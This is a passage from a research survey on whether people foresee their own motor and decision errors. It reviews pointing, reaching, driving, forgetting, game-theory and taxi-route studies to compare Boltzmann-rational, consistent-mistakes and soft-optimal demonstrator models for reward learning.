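In 2003 Trommershäuser, Maloney and Landy asked people to point rapidly at a touch screen that showed a green and a red circle, each about 18 mm across and partly overlapping. Touching the green circle earned 100 points, touching the red one lost 100 or 500 depending on the round, and a touch in the overlap counted for both. Someone who aims at the middle of the green circle will sometimes hit the red one, so the aim that earns the most points on average is off-centre, away from the red. How far off-centre depends on the penalty, the overlap and how much the person's touches scatter.

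People moved their aim as the penalties and positions changed. Zhang, Daw and Maloney (2013), in *Testing Whether Humans Have an Accurate Model of Their Own Motor Uncertainty*, report that they earned between 92% and 107% of what the best aim was expected to earn for someone with their scatter. (A lucky run can bring in more than the expected amount.)

Other tasks gave similar results. Dean, Wu and Maloney (2007), in *Trading off speed and accuracy in rapid, goal-directed movements*, used a target that lost value as time passed. Hurrying raised the reward for a hit but made a miss more likely. Of the 16 subjects, 13 balanced speed and accuracy about as well as possible. Hudson, Maloney and Landy (2008), in *Optimal Compensation for Temporal Uncertainty in Movement Planning*, rewarded movements that ended within a time window and penalised some that ended too early or too late. People allowed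 almost optimally for the variation in their own timing and for extra variation that the experimenters added.

The natural way to model pointing as a Markov decision process is to treat the aim as the action and the scatter as execution noise, which is part of the transition probabilities. The optimal Q-value of an aim is then its average score over the possible touches, so a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator will usually aim away from the red circle, and so will a fully optimal one. A single tap also leaves no later choices to anticipate, so all three noisy demonstrators behave alike. Pointing experiments therefore show that people can plan around the imprecision of their hands, but give no reason to prefer one of the three models.

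### How well people know their own scatter

High earnings are also weaker evidence of self-knowledge than they seem. Zhang and colleagues simulated a person in the two-circle task who believes that their touches fall evenly within a disc, when they actually cluster in the middle and thin out gradually. This simulated person aimed, on average, less than 1 mm from the best spot and earned 97% of the maximum.

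To test people's beliefs more directly, Zhang and colleagues trained 18 people to hit a target within a time limit and measured their scatter. Everyone's scatter was taller than it was wide, typically by a factor of 1.44. The researchers then showed them pairs of targets, a rectangle and a circle, and asked which would be easier to hit. They did not reach for the targets while choosing, but they knew they would later try to hit a few of their chosen targets for money.

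Someone whose touches scatter more vertically than horizontally should find an upright rectangle easier to hit than the same rectangle on its side. Most people's choices showed no sign of this. Eight of the 18 seemed to choose the target with the larger area. The other ten took account of how touches cluster, but eight of them chose as if their touches scattered equally in all directions. Four of the ten judged the overall size of their scatter about right, four underestimated it and two overestimated it.

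Hudson, Tassinari and Landy (2010), in *Compensation for Changing Motor Uncertainty*, found the same failure in people making actual reaching movements. The experimenters increased the sideways scatter of each person's reaches by randomly shifting the visible result of each movement. People adjusted their aim correctly for the overall increase in error, but as if the error were equally large in every direction.

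People who misjudge their own imprecision plan with the wrong transition probabilities. A learner that assumes they know how imprecise they are will attribute the resulting misjudgements to their preferences.

### Too close to the edge

When a reward grows right up to the edge of a penalty, many people aim too close to the edge. In a 2013 experiment by O'Brien and Ahmed, people earned points by moving a cursor as near as they dared to the edge of a virtual cliff, some with an arm and some by leaning with the whole body. According to *Threat affects risk preferences in movement decision making* (O'Brien and Ahmed, 2015), people went closer to the edge than a planner who maximised average points would have, and more so when leaning.

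Perhaps they did not know how much their movements varied. Ota, Shinya and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Sub-optimality in motor planning is not improved by explicit observation*, where 21 people reached with a pen towards a line 30 cm away. They scored more points the closer they came to the line, but nothing if they crossed it. Someone whose reaches have a standard deviation of 2 cm should aim about 3.5 cm short of the line, and would then cross it on 3.9% of reaches. Most participants aimed closer to the line than was best for them.

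Everyone made 350 reaches on each of two days and saw where each one ended. On the second day, 11 of them also saw a picture of their last 50 endpoints after every 50 reaches. The picture did not help: their aim was off by 0.39 cm on average, compared with 0.30 cm for the ten who saw no picture. The researchers calculated that the data were about three times as likely if the picture had no effect as if it improved people's aim.

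In a final task that required no fast movement, people dragged a drawing of their own scatter to where they thought it would earn the most points. They had no time limit and still misplaced it. They did better with a flat distribution that had sharp ends, where the solution is to put the leading end on the line. This suggests that at least part of their difficulty was in weighing the points against the risk, even when they could see how large the risk was.

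The results also don't look like noisy choice among aims. People who aimed too close to the line on the first day tended to do so on the second, whereas a softmax would make a person's aim vary from one reach to the next. A softmax would also put the average aim farther from the line than the best aim, because the expected score falls more steeply as the aim moves towards the line than as it moves away.

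The mistake hardly affected what people earned, however. Suppose the score falls in a straight line from 100 at the boundary to zero at 7 cm from the start, which reproduces the 3.9%. A person with a scatter of 2 cm can average about 81 points per reach, and aiming 0.39 cm too close loses 0.3 of a point. Ota and colleagues paid 1 yen per 100 points, so this person would lose about 1 yen over a day's 350 reaches. The earlier findings of near-optimal earnings are therefore compatible with the later findings of faulty aim, and neither is much evidence of what people do when a mistake is expensive.

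In *Competition Rather Than Observation and Cooperation Facilitates Optimal Motor Planning* (Tanae, Ota and Takiyama, 2021), 42 people did a similar task and again aimed too close to the line when alone. The researchers then divided them into seven groups of six. One group competed with a computer opponent that gradually moved its aim further back, and by the end this group's aim did not differ significantly from the best aim. Working with a partner or watching one had no significant effect. Competition cannot have changed how far people's hands strayed, so something besides this scatter affects where they aim. But six people are too few to show that the group had become optimal. The opponent finished further back than the best aim, so the group may just have followed it part of the way.

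The largest and newest of these experiments, *The role of feedback for sensorimotor decisions under risk* (Wolf, Belopolsky and Lappe, 2026), recorded the eye movements of 120 psychology students, who had to look quickly at a bar. Looking at one half of the bar earned points, and looking at the other half lost them. Both amounts grew towards the middle, where the penalty was twice the reward. In the second half of the experiment, the computer added random error to each recorded position. Participants were told only that it was using a different method to work out where they had looked.

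People became more cautious, but not by enough. On average they moved their aim 0.09 degrees of visual angle away from the middle, when they needed to move it 0.24 to 0.28 degrees to allow for the added error. Wolf and colleagues suggest that people may have blamed the equipment for some of the error. Individuals also differed widely, and in five of the six groups, aims that were too risky were about as common as aims that were too cautious.

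People who saw their score after every eye movement did best. They did better than those who saw summaries of their last 30 movements, even though summaries should be more useful for estimating one's own scatter. This suggests that people find a good aim partly by trial and error, noticing which aims score well. An agent that learns this way can end up aiming at a safe distance from a penalty without representing its own imprecision.

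### Keeping back without ever falling

Trial and error cannot explain why people are cautious about an accident they have never had. In *The Tuning of Human Motor Response to Risk*, Dunning, Ghoreyshi and colleagues (2015) had 12 people steer a simulated car along a winding two-lane road by tilting a tablet computer. Faster runs earned more points. Driving on the line between the lanes slowed the car, and touching the grass beside the road almost stopped it. In some runs the car jolted randomly from side to side, by an amount that varied from run to run. In others, water replaced the grass on one or both sides, and driving into it lost an extra 500 points.

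With stronger jolts, drivers moved towards the middle of the road, accepting the slower speed there. They also moved towards the middle when both sides had water instead of grass. Over the four lowest levels of jolting, their average position was 34% of the way from the centre to the edge with grass on both sides and 21% with water on both sides. When only one side had water, they spent around 90% or more of the time in the lane farther from it, and ran onto the grass more than twice as often as when both sides had grass.

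Nobody left the grass-lined road when there was no jolting or only the lowest level of it. Yet even then, people kept further from the edge when there was water beyond it. Dunning and colleagues conclude that people predict failures they have not experienced. The researchers did not calculate the best position on the road, so the experiment shows that people responded to the danger, but not whether they responded too much.

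Trent and Ahmed (2013), in *Learning from the value of your mistakes*, found a subtler precaution. Nine people pushed a robotic handle towards a target while the robot pushed it to the left with a force that changed from trial to trial. After a strong push, people normally leaned further right on the next attempt. The researchers then placed a virtual cliff 2.5 cm to the right of the path, a distance chosen so that few movements would reach the edge. At first, crossing the edge made the robot drag the hand away, but after 50 trials only a warning remained. With the cliff there, people corrected less after being pushed left, which made them less likely to overshoot to the right.

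Height seems to affect even people's estimates of what they can do. In *Perceiving action boundaries for overhead reaching in a height-related situation* (Lin and Linkenauger, 2021), people in virtual reality practised reaching upwards with an arm that was longer or shorter than their own, or that kept changing length. They then estimated how high they could reach, and gave lower estimates on the edge of a virtual rooftop than on the ground, although the building's height did not change the arm's length. Lin and Linkenauger also cite studies in which infants and adults passing through narrow doorways left more room when a misjudgement would make them fall than when it would only get them stuck.

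### Misjudged scatter or a taste for risk?

A person's distance from an edge depends on how much they think they will miss by and on how they feel about the gamble. Where they aim cannot separate the two. In the reaching task with the line at 30 cm, consider two people whose scatter is really 2 cm, and for whom the best aim is 3.5 cm short:

- The first cares only about average points but believes that their scatter is 1.5 cm. This person aims 2.9 cm short.
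- The second knows their scatter exactly but likes big scores, and values each score by its square, so that 100 points are worth four times as much as 50. This person also aims 2.9 cm short.

The overconfident person and the one who likes risk both cross the line on about 7% of reaches, so a learner that watched only their reaches could not tell them apart. Excessive caution could likewise come from overestimating one's own scatter or from risk aversion.

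O'Brien and Ahmed tried to separate the two in their 2015 experiment. Twenty people moved a cursor by reaching or leaning, at ground level and then at the edge of a platform 0.8 m high. The researchers measured each person's scatter and used it to set target widths that gave that person a known chance of a hit, from 5% to 95%. People then chose between pairs of targets with different prizes, of up to $48. Because the chances were fixed, the choices should reveal attitudes to risk.

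On the ground, people chose the riskier target 62% of the time when leaning and 56% when reaching. O'Brien and Ahmed suspect that people underestimated how much their movements varied when leaning. But a model that allowed for this misjudgement described the choices no better, and the estimated misjudgement did not differ significantly from zero. On the platform, people sweated more and their movements became less variable. When leaning, they also gave more weight to small probabilities, though the evidence is weak (p = 0.049), and they chose the riskier target as often as before. Missing a target never made anyone fall, so the experiment shows how fear affects a gamble for money but provides little evidence about how people plan to avoid a fall.

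Nagengast, Braun and Wolpert (2011), in *Risk-sensitivity and the mean-variance trade-off*, measured attitudes to risk in units of effort. On each trial, people could accept a fixed amount of pushing against a spring or try to hit a small target. A hit meant less pushing than the fixed amount, and a miss meant more. At each of five levels of variance, the researchers adjusted the gamble's average effort until a person chose it half the time. A risk-neutral person should reach that point at the same average effort every time. Of the 14 people, nine were risk-seeking, meaning they accepted a higher average effort as the variance grew. Two were risk-averse and three were roughly neutral.

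This design also relies on people knowing how often they will hit the target. Someone who overestimates their hit rate will think the gamble takes less effort than it does. The mistake matters more when a hit and a miss differ more in effort, which is also when the variance is larger. Overconfidence could therefore produce the same pattern as a liking for risk.

Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by having people choose between a rectangle and a circle as the target to hit. Both targets carry the same prize, so anyone who wants it should choose the one they think they are more likely to hit, whatever their attitude to risk. This holds even if they exaggerate small chances or play down large ones, as long as a higher chance still seems higher to them. An experimenter could use such choices to find out how large a person thinks their scatter is, then work out the best aim for someone with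 that belief. Only the difference between that aim and the person's actual aim would then be attributed to their attitude to risk.

Asking people to compare a target with a stated chance, such as a 75% chance on a spinner, would be simpler but less reliable. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Wu, Delgado and Maloney, which found that people underestimate small chances of hitting a target and overestimate large ones, the opposite of what they do in ordinary lotteries.

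### When does imprecision count as a choice?

Whether scatter is execution noise or choice noise depends partly on what the modeller calls an action. A learner can observe only where a person's hand ends up, not where they were aiming, and might treat that final position as the person's choice.

A softmax over endpoints would model the reaching task poorly. It makes the most valuable endpoint, exactly on the line, the most common. With β at 0.1 per point, endpoints would become rarer with distance from the line on the near side, and almost none would fall beyond it, where they score nothing. Real endpoints form a bell curve centred a few centimetres short of the line, with a few per cent beyond it. All three models of a noisy demonstrator would make the same wrong prediction, because each reach is a final choice, with no later choices to anticipate. To predict people's caution here, the learner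 has to treat the aim as the choice and the scatter as random error added to it.

Motor scatter also persists when a mistake would be serious, whereas softmax errors nearly disappear. O'Brien and Ahmed found that people moved more steadily at a height but still had enough scatter to need a margin, as they would with the fixed-rate slips discussed earlier.

The driving task is harder to classify because it consists of many small decisions. The jolts are clearly execution noise, as the computer adds them after the driver has acted. But in the runs without jolts, the only errors were the driver's own, which a modeller could describe as noisy choices of how far to tilt the tablet. A Boltzmann-rational driver would then expect to steer perfectly from the next moment on and have little reason to move away from the water, but people did move away, as a consistent-mistakes driver might.

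This is the strongest evidence from any of these experiments that people foresee errors of choice, but it is still weak. The drivers may instead have been allowing for unsteady hands or for bends they saw too late. They may also have carried over a habit from the runs with jolts, which were mixed in with the others. Some may just have disliked the water more than the 500 points warranted.

Risk aversion complicates the comparison further, though in principle it cannot replace foresight. Boltzmann-rational people expect to make no mistakes in their later choices, so they see no added risk in those choices. But real movements always involve some execution noise, which is enough to make a risk-averse person keep away from an edge.

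An experiment can remove the effect of risk attitudes by using Ke's comparison between a menu and the matching lottery. The experimenter first records how often a person picks the worse of two options by mistake, then lets them choose between facing those options again and having a computer pick with the same error rate. Both give the same prizes with the same probabilities, so someone who foresees their own mistakes should be indifferent, whatever their attitude to risk. A second choice, between facing the options again and getting the better one for certain, separates the other two models.

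| Demonstrator | Own later choice, or a computer with the same error rate | Own later choice, or the better option for certain |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | prefers own choice | indifferent |
| Consistent-mistakes | indifferent | prefers the certain option |
| Soft-optimal | prefers own choice | prefers own choice |

The options have to be hard to tell apart but easy to select, for instance two large buttons whose values the person must work out in a few seconds. If the buttons were small and close together, the mistakes would be slips of the hand, and a Boltzmann-rational person would foresee them too. The person also has to care only about the prizes. Someone who enjoys being in control, or who would rather not do the arithmetic, might choose differently for reasons unrelated to foresight. The experimenter can check for this by making mistakes rarer, for example by allowing more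 time, and lowering the computer's error rate to match. A preference that comes from overlooking one's own mistakes should then shrink, while a liking for control should remain.

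## Do people foresee their own errors when they plan and decide?

The three models of a noisy demonstrator disagree only about errors of choice, such as picking the worse of two options, and not about errors of movement, such as a hand missing its target. To test whether people foresee errors of choice, an experimenter needs an earlier decision in which people should take those errors into account, such as whether to pay for a reminder or avoid a hard problem. Economists have long studied such decisions in people who give in to temptation, and they call people who foresee this "sophisticated" and people who don't "naive".

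### Temptation and noise

A person with present bias gives extra weight to immediate burdens and benefits. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2016) describes someone who has to write a report that takes more effort the longer they wait. Suppose it takes 1 unit of effort on Thursday, 1.5 on Friday and 2.25 on Saturday, and the person counts today's effort double.

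A naive agent believes that its later selves will plan without the bias. On Thursday it compares 2 with 1.5 and puts the report off, expecting to write it on Friday. On Friday it compares 3 with 2.25 and puts it off again. A sophisticated agent knows that its Friday self would put the report off, so on Thursday it compares 2 with 2.25 and writes the report that day.

In these terms, the Boltzmann-rational demonstrator is naive about its own noise and the consistent-mistakes demonstrator is sophisticated about it. The soft-optimal demonstrator also foresees its randomness, but counts it as a benefit. Between naive and sophisticated is the partially naive agent, which knows that it has a bias but misjudges its size. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the aim is to minimize cost, an agent that overestimates its bias can't do much harm, but one that underestimates it can do as badly as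 a fully naive agent, whose costs can grow exponentially with the size of the task.

Foreseeing random error usually changes behaviour much less than foreseeing temptation. Suppose the person with the report has no present bias but chooses by a softmax with β = 2. A Boltzmann-rational person writes it on Thursday 73% of the time, and a consistent-mistakes person does so 78% of the time. When the person was tempted, foresight raised this from never to always. Foresight matters less here because a noisy person makes the wrong choice on Friday only 18% of the time, while a tempted person is certain to make it. A softmax also makes larger errors even rarer.

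The remedies differ too. A tempted person wants to postpone when Friday comes and would resent being held to the plan, while someone who merely slips would be glad of a correction. One example of sophistication that Kleinberg and colleagues give is people locking their savings into plans that are costly to change. This is evidence that people expect to want the money too soon, but we can infer little from it about whether they expect to make accidental mistakes.

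### Forgetting

In *Forgetting We Forget* (2011), Ericson let students choose between a guaranteed payment and one they would get only if they remembered to send an email five months later. According to Rodemeier (2020), in *Buy Baits and Consumer Sophistication*, the students' choices implied they thought they had at least a 76% chance of sending it, but only 53% did. A student with these beliefs would choose $20 for sending the email over a guaranteed $15, but would receive only $10.60 on average.

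Tasoff and Letzler (2014), in *Everyone believes in redemption*, found a larger gap with a form that students had to post. The expected rate of posting was at least 79%, but the actual rate was 30%. Telling people how few of an earlier group had sent the form narrowed the gap by only 7 percentage points, and reminding them of the deadline narrowed it by 8.

Both experiments measured foresight and found too little of it. But the 76% and 79% are minimums for how confident the students were that they would remember. A student who dislikes risk, or finds it a nuisance to send an email, would need to be more confident to make the same choices. So the students may have expected to forget sometimes, or may have been sure they would remember.

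Rodemeier found much better foresight among more than 600,000 visitors to the website of a large European furniture retailer. Some saw a rebate that they had to claim by entering a code at the checkout, some saw the same rebate with a promised reminder, and others saw a discount that the shop applied automatically. By comparing how many buyers claimed the rebate with and without the reminder, Rodemeier found that they had a 78% chance of remembering it on their own. A promised reminder should attract extra buyers only if shoppers think they might otherwise forget. From the size of this effect on purchases, Rodemeier estimated that shoppers put their chance of remembering at 73%.

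The same shoppers badly misjudged the nuisance of finding and entering the code, which Rodemeier valued at about €20. Even with a reminder, 20 percentage points fewer buyers received the price cut than when it was automatic, yet the two offers attracted buyers about equally well. This failing is different because a shopper who decides at the checkout that the code is not worth the trouble may be choosing correctly at that point, even though they had wrongly predicted how much trouble it would be.

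Shoppers may have done better than the students because they had seen such rebates before and had to remember for minutes rather than months. The 73% is an average from a fitted model, so some people may expect never to forget while others expect to forget constantly.

It is also debatable whether forgetting is a choice. A modeller could treat it as mistakenly choosing to do nothing, which a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator would not foresee. But the modeller could equally treat it as an event that happens to the person, like a late train, which all three demonstrators would allow for.

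### Paying to make fewer mistakes

Another way to measure foresight is to see how much people will pay for help. Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues (2022), in *Is Attention Produced Optimally?*, reason that if a reminder raises someone's chance of finishing a task by 29 percentage points, each extra dollar of reward for finishing should make the reminder worth about 29 cents more to them. People who find reminders annoying will pay less at every level of reward, but this doesn't affect the increase per dollar.

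In one experiment, 2,306 people recruited online could earn a bonus for completing a survey that opened two days to six weeks later. Before learning their own bonus and delay, they stated how much they would pay for three reminder emails under each combination of bonus and delay. In another experiment, 1,465 people judged whether more of the 100 small sums in an image, such as 10 + 12 = 23, were right or wrong. They could pay for an easier version, which had either ten sums or a much more lopsided mix of right and wrong ones.

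| Help on offer | Rise in success rate | Expected rise in payment per extra $1 of reward | Actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminders, bonus of $3 or $4 | 29 points | $0.29 | $0.07 |
| Reminders, bonus of $11 or $12 | 16 points | $0.16 | $0.02 |
| Fewer sums, first round | 19 points | $0.19 | $0.10 |
| Fewer sums, second round | 19 points | $0.19 | $0.03 |
| More lopsided mix, first round | 26 points | $0.26 | −$0.01 |
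| More lopsided mix, second round | 26 points | $0.26 | $0.03 |

The expected rises are for someone who knows how often they will err with and without the help. For someone who expects never to err, the rise would be zero, and most of the results are closer to zero than to full foresight. Bronchetti and colleagues estimate that people underestimated the effect of the reminders by 84%. (A third experiment, in which 1,373 students and alumni could use a planning tool for an online coding course, pointed the same way but was too imprecise to rule out full foresight.)

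The image task tests the three models better, because its errors are plainly errors of choice. Both answers are equally easy to give, and the person gives the wrong one because the sums are hard to judge. A Boltzmann-rational person would expect to answer correctly however many sums there were, and would pay for fewer only to save effort. The 10 cents for fewer sums in the first round is about halfway between what that person would pay and what someone with full foresight would pay.

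Practice did not help. The payment for fewer sums responded less to the prize in the second round than in the first, mainly among people whose feedback showed they had done at least as well on the long version as on the short one. They seem to have given too much weight to a few lucky answers.

These people may have been less naive than they seemed, for two reasons. First, as Bronchetti and colleagues point out, someone may know that they forget things but doubt that an email will help. Second, people make mistakes when stating a price. When Dean and McNeill used similar price lists on the same recruitment site as the reminder experiment, 48% of the people in their main experiment failed basic checks, for example by turning down a side payment larger than anything the alternative could earn them. If many people fill in such lists carelessly, the prices they state will vary too little with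 the prize, whatever they believe about their own errors.

The method also can't distinguish between the two models that include foresight. As the prize for a right answer grows, a soft-optimal person values the task more, at a rate equal to their chance of answering correctly. The same is true of a consistent-mistakes person if the prize doesn't affect their accuracy. Both should therefore pay 19 cents more per dollar of prize for a 19-point gain in accuracy. The soft-optimal model's entropy bonus would affect the total a person is willing to pay, but the method ignores that total because boredom and effort would affect it too.

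People appear more aware of their errors when asked about them directly. In *Cognitive Uncertainty* (2023), Enke and Graeber had people price a gamble and then state how sure they were that the price was close to what the gamble was worth to them. Many were far from sure, and the less sure they were, the less their prices responded to the odds. So people have some awareness of their own noise, but the question came after the decision, and no earlier choice depended on the answer. Bronchetti and colleagues note that many shoppers can say how high the sales tax is and still ignore it when they buy.

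### Avoiding hard choices

Someone who expects to choose badly might prefer not to have a choice. In *Complexity and Sophistication*, Carvalho and Silverman (2019) gave 700 Americans 25 investment problems each, in which they divided money between assets whose payoffs depended on a coin toss. Half the participants saw two assets. The other half saw five, but the three extra assets were mixtures of the first two, so the same payoffs were available. People chose a portfolio that was clearly worse than another available one 37% of the time with five assets, compared with 28% with two.

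Some people could skip the investment problem and take a fixed payment of between $2 and $20. Having this option lowered their expected payoffs, by an average of about $2, from $27, among those with five assets. The least skilled, judged by tests of numeracy, financial literacy and consistency, lost nearly $5 out of $24. In 38% of their choices, they took a fixed payment smaller than they could have guaranteed themselves by dividing their money between the assets in the right proportions, compared with 5% for the most skilled.

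The least skilled people opted out more often than they would have if they had foreseen their errors correctly and cared only about average earnings. They made more errors when they had to invest, but people of the same skill who had to invest still earned more on average, even with their errors. Those who opted out may have overestimated their errors, disliked the risk or wanted to avoid the work. Some may also have opted out by mistake, since the choice of whether to invest is noisy too.

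Carvalho and Silverman favour the explanation that people opt out because choosing takes work. They fitted a model in which people must pay attention to learn what each option is worth, and attention has a cost. Choices in the model follow a form of softmax with the attention cost in place of 1/β. They estimate that this cost was more than twice as high for the less skilled half of the participants. If everyone was risk-neutral, the difference would account for 39% of the extra money this half gave up. They call opting out sophisticated to the extent that attention costs explain it. But the model assumes that people know these costs, so a good fit does not show whether they foresee their errors.

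Dean and McNeill tested whether people would pay to keep a choice or to remove it. Workers on a recruitment site could earn 20 cents for solving 20 additions or 40 cents for solving 50. They chose between contracts that offered only one target and a flexible contract that offered both. A consistent-mistakes worker who knew which target suited them would have a reason to prefer the contract that offered only that target. Of the 124 workers who passed the checks, only 6% paid to avoid flexibility, while 35% paid to have it.

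The workers had done a session under each of the three contracts before choosing, and their choices matched how they had worked. Of those who had used the lower target and were not indifferent, 96% were willing to pay to have it available alongside the higher one. This is fairly good evidence that they expected changes in how much they would feel like working. It is weaker evidence that they failed to foresee their own mistakes, because the smallest price on the list was one cent. With 40 cents at stake, a worker might foresee some risk of choosing the wrong target and still not pay a cent to remove it.

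### Expecting errors in a game

In the centipede game, two players alternate moves. On each move, a player either takes the larger of two piles of money, leaving the other player the smaller one, or passes, which doubles both piles. In the version that McKelvey and Palfrey ran in 1992, the piles started at 40 and 10 cents and the game lasted at most four or six moves. Selfish players who never err would take on the first move. The last player does better by taking than by passing, so the player before should take instead of passing, and so on back to the start. In the experiment, players took on the first move in only 7% of the four-move games and 1% of the six-move ones.

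McKelvey and Palfrey explained this in 1998 with agent quantal response equilibrium, in which every player chooses by a softmax and knows that the others do too. *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018) describes players' beliefs as consistent with the noisy choices that result from them. Passing early becomes attractive because the other player may pass by mistake later, when the piles are large.

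Each player also moves again later and expects to err then too, so this is a consistent-mistakes model for games. It predicts the later moves of the four-move game fairly well but the first one badly:

| Move in the four-move game | Observed rate of taking | Agent quantal response equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7% | 25% |
| 2 | 38% | 32% |
| 3 | 64% | 68% |
| 4 | 75% | 94% |

A rival model, in which players sometimes err but nobody expects it, did far worse. It fit best when every player chose at random with even odds at every move, according to the corrected figures in McKelvey and Palfrey's (2015) erratum. People evidently behave as if someone will err, but the comparison does not show whether they expect errors from themselves or only from their opponents.

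The published figures allow a rough check. The next table keeps β at its fitted values, 1.70 per dollar in the four-move game and 0.61 in the six-move game. In every column but the last, players foresee their opponents' noise, and these columns differ only in how players value their own later moves. The entries are negative log-likelihoods, so lower numbers mean a better fit. Those in the first and last columns are McKelvey and Palfrey's, and those in the other two follow from the models' definitions.

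| Game | Own errors foreseen | Own errors overlooked | Own randomness earns an entropy bonus | Coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four moves | 425 | 417 | 409 | 527 |
| Six moves | 534 | 510 | 473 | 797 |

Players who foresee their own errors fit worst of the three kinds, and soft-optimal players fit best, because people pass early even more often than agent quantal response equilibrium predicts. Overlooking one's own later errors makes passing more attractive, and an entropy bonus makes it more attractive still. Anything else that favours passing would also improve the fit, including kindness to the other player or a failure to think all the way to the end of the game. McKelvey and Palfrey's version with a second free parameter reached 403 and 454, better than any of the three. The centipede data therefore do not support the idea that people foresee their own errors, but they are poor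 evidence against it.

### Planning several steps ahead

Psychologists who model planning also have to decide how a person values later choices, and they have often assumed that the person will choose the best option. In a 2012 experiment by Huys and colleagues, people learned a small network of states in which each move won or lost a fixed amount, then planned sequences of moves. They tended to stop considering a route once it began with a large loss, even if it led to a larger gain. In the fitted models, the person has some chance of stopping thinking ahead, but otherwise values each move by the best moves that could follow it. A softmax applies only to the current move.

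Daw and colleagues introduced the widely used two-step task in 2011. The first choice usually leads to one of two pairs of options, and the second choice is between the options in that pair. The standard model of the task mixes both rules. Its planning part values a pair by its better option. Its habit-learning part uses a form of SARSA, the algorithm from the cliff walk, so it picks up the effects of the person's own errors without foreseeing them. Neither experiment measures whether people foresee their own errors, because the models fitted to the data already assume an answer.

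Replacing the maximum with an average would make little difference in so short a task. When one choice between two options remains, a consistent-mistakes person foresees a loss of at most 0.278/β. If β is the same for the first and second choices, multiplying by β gives the largest possible effect on the log-odds of the first choice, which is 0.28 for any β and would move a person from 50% to 57%. In the two-step task, each first choice leads to its usual pair only 70% of the time and to the other pair 30% of the time, so the largest effect shrinks to 0.11, or from 50% to 53%. An experimenter would need around 2,500 first choices to detect it reliably, even if all of them involved the pair of options with the largest effect. Longer plans are more promising for detecting the effect because the foreseen losses add up.

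None of these experiments cleanly separates the three models. The image task of Bronchetti and colleagues comes closest, because it changes how easily people err and measures beforehand how much they value the change. It would be a better test if people could also choose between answering themselves and having a computer answer with the same error rate, for prizes of different sizes. If both are right 70% of the time, a Boltzmann-rational person should pay 30 cents more to keep the decision for every extra dollar of prize, while someone who foresees their errors should pay the same amount whatever the prize. A liking for control could make people pay more overall, but it should not make the payment grow with the prize.

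## Which model better predicts recorded human behaviour?

A driver crossing a city passes through dozens of junctions, so foreseen errors can add up more than in a short laboratory task. Researchers have used GPS records of which way people went at each junction to compare models of noisy demonstrators. They have mostly compared the Boltzmann-rational and soft-optimal models and left out the consistent-mistakes model.

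### Taxi routes in Pittsburgh

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues collected GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers over 12 weeks for *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008). They split more than 100,000 miles of driving into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30% as too short, too circular or too noisy. They inferred rewards from a fifth of the remaining trips and tested the predictions on the other 7,403, giving each model the origin and destination. The reward function weighted 22 features of a route, such as the miles of each road type and the number of left turns, with the same weights for all drivers.

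Their "action-based" model is the Boltzmann-rational one. Their maximum-entropy model is soft-optimal on a road map, where every turn has only one possible outcome. They also tested the fastest route and maximum margin planning. The latter looks for weights that make the drivers' routes score clearly better than the alternatives, but it gives no probabilities.

| Prediction | Route distance matched | Trips matched for at least 90% of their distance | Average log probability |
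|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Boltzmann-rational, most probable route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Boltzmann-rational, lowest-cost route | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Soft-optimal, most probable route | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

The last column gives the average log probability that each model assigned to the driver's actual route. A typical route had a probability of about 1 in 940 under the soft-optimal model and 1 in 2,700 under the Boltzmann-rational one. The soft-optimal model's lead was statistically significant on all three measures. Its lead in matched distance was only 1.5 percentage points, whereas the Boltzmann-rational model beat the fastest route by 5 points.

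The gap in log probability may partly reflect the test setup. To save computing time, the researchers let the maximum-entropy model choose only among a fixed set of reasonably good routes, and they describe no such limit for the action-based model. If the action-based model could take any turn, and only about 35% of its probability fell on those routes, the limit alone would explain the gap. However, Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) found in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the published algorithm is only approximate and that exact computation infers rewards more accurately, so the maximum-entropy model might have scored higher with exact computation.

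### Equal routes with unequal probabilities

Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference between the models with three equally good routes from A to B. Routes 1 and 2 share their first stretch and then split, while route 3 is separate all the way. A Boltzmann-rational driver first chooses between two equally good roads out of A, so takes route 3 half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. A soft-optimal driver in effect applies one softmax to whole routes, so takes each a third of the time. If all three routes leave B by different roads, the Boltzmann-rational driver also takes each a third of the time when driving back to A, even though the routes are the same.

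Computer scientists call this label bias, a term from research on labelling sequences. It can make a worse route the most probable one. Suppose routes 1 and 2 take 10 minutes, route 3 takes 11, and β is 0.2 per minute. The Boltzmann-rational driver takes route 3 on 45% of trips and each of the others on 27%. The soft-optimal driver takes route 3 on 29% and each of the others on 35%.

In the taxi results, predicting the lowest-cost route instead of the most probable one removes this distortion, but raises the Boltzmann-rational model's matched distance by only 0.44 points. The other 1.05 points of the soft-optimal model's lead come from differences between the weights the learner inferred under the two models.

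Label bias does not depend on whether drivers foresee their mistakes. When the three routes are equally good, no turn is a mistake, so a consistent-mistakes driver also takes route 3 half the time. Foresight changes a driver's choices only if some later turn is worse than another, and then its effect is opposite to that of the soft-optimal model's entropy bonus. In the earlier example of the ring road and the town, foreseeing mistakes makes the turn into town less likely, while the bonus makes it more likely.

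The taxi results are therefore weak evidence about foresight, and if anything they count against it. The drivers may also have had reasons not shown on the map, such as traffic or a passenger's wishes. The soft-optimal model suits such temporary reasons because it is equivalent to a model of changing tastes.

An equal split is not always the better prediction either. In *A Recursive Logit Model with Choice Aversion*, Knies, Lorca and Melo (2020) discuss a network of the same shape and call a split of 50%, 25% and 25% more sensible than equal thirds, because two of the routes overlap. A driver would probably regard routes 1 and 2 as one route with two endings if they differ only in their last block, but equal thirds seem more reasonable if they share only the first block. Neither standard model accounts for how much the routes overlap.

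### The recursive logit

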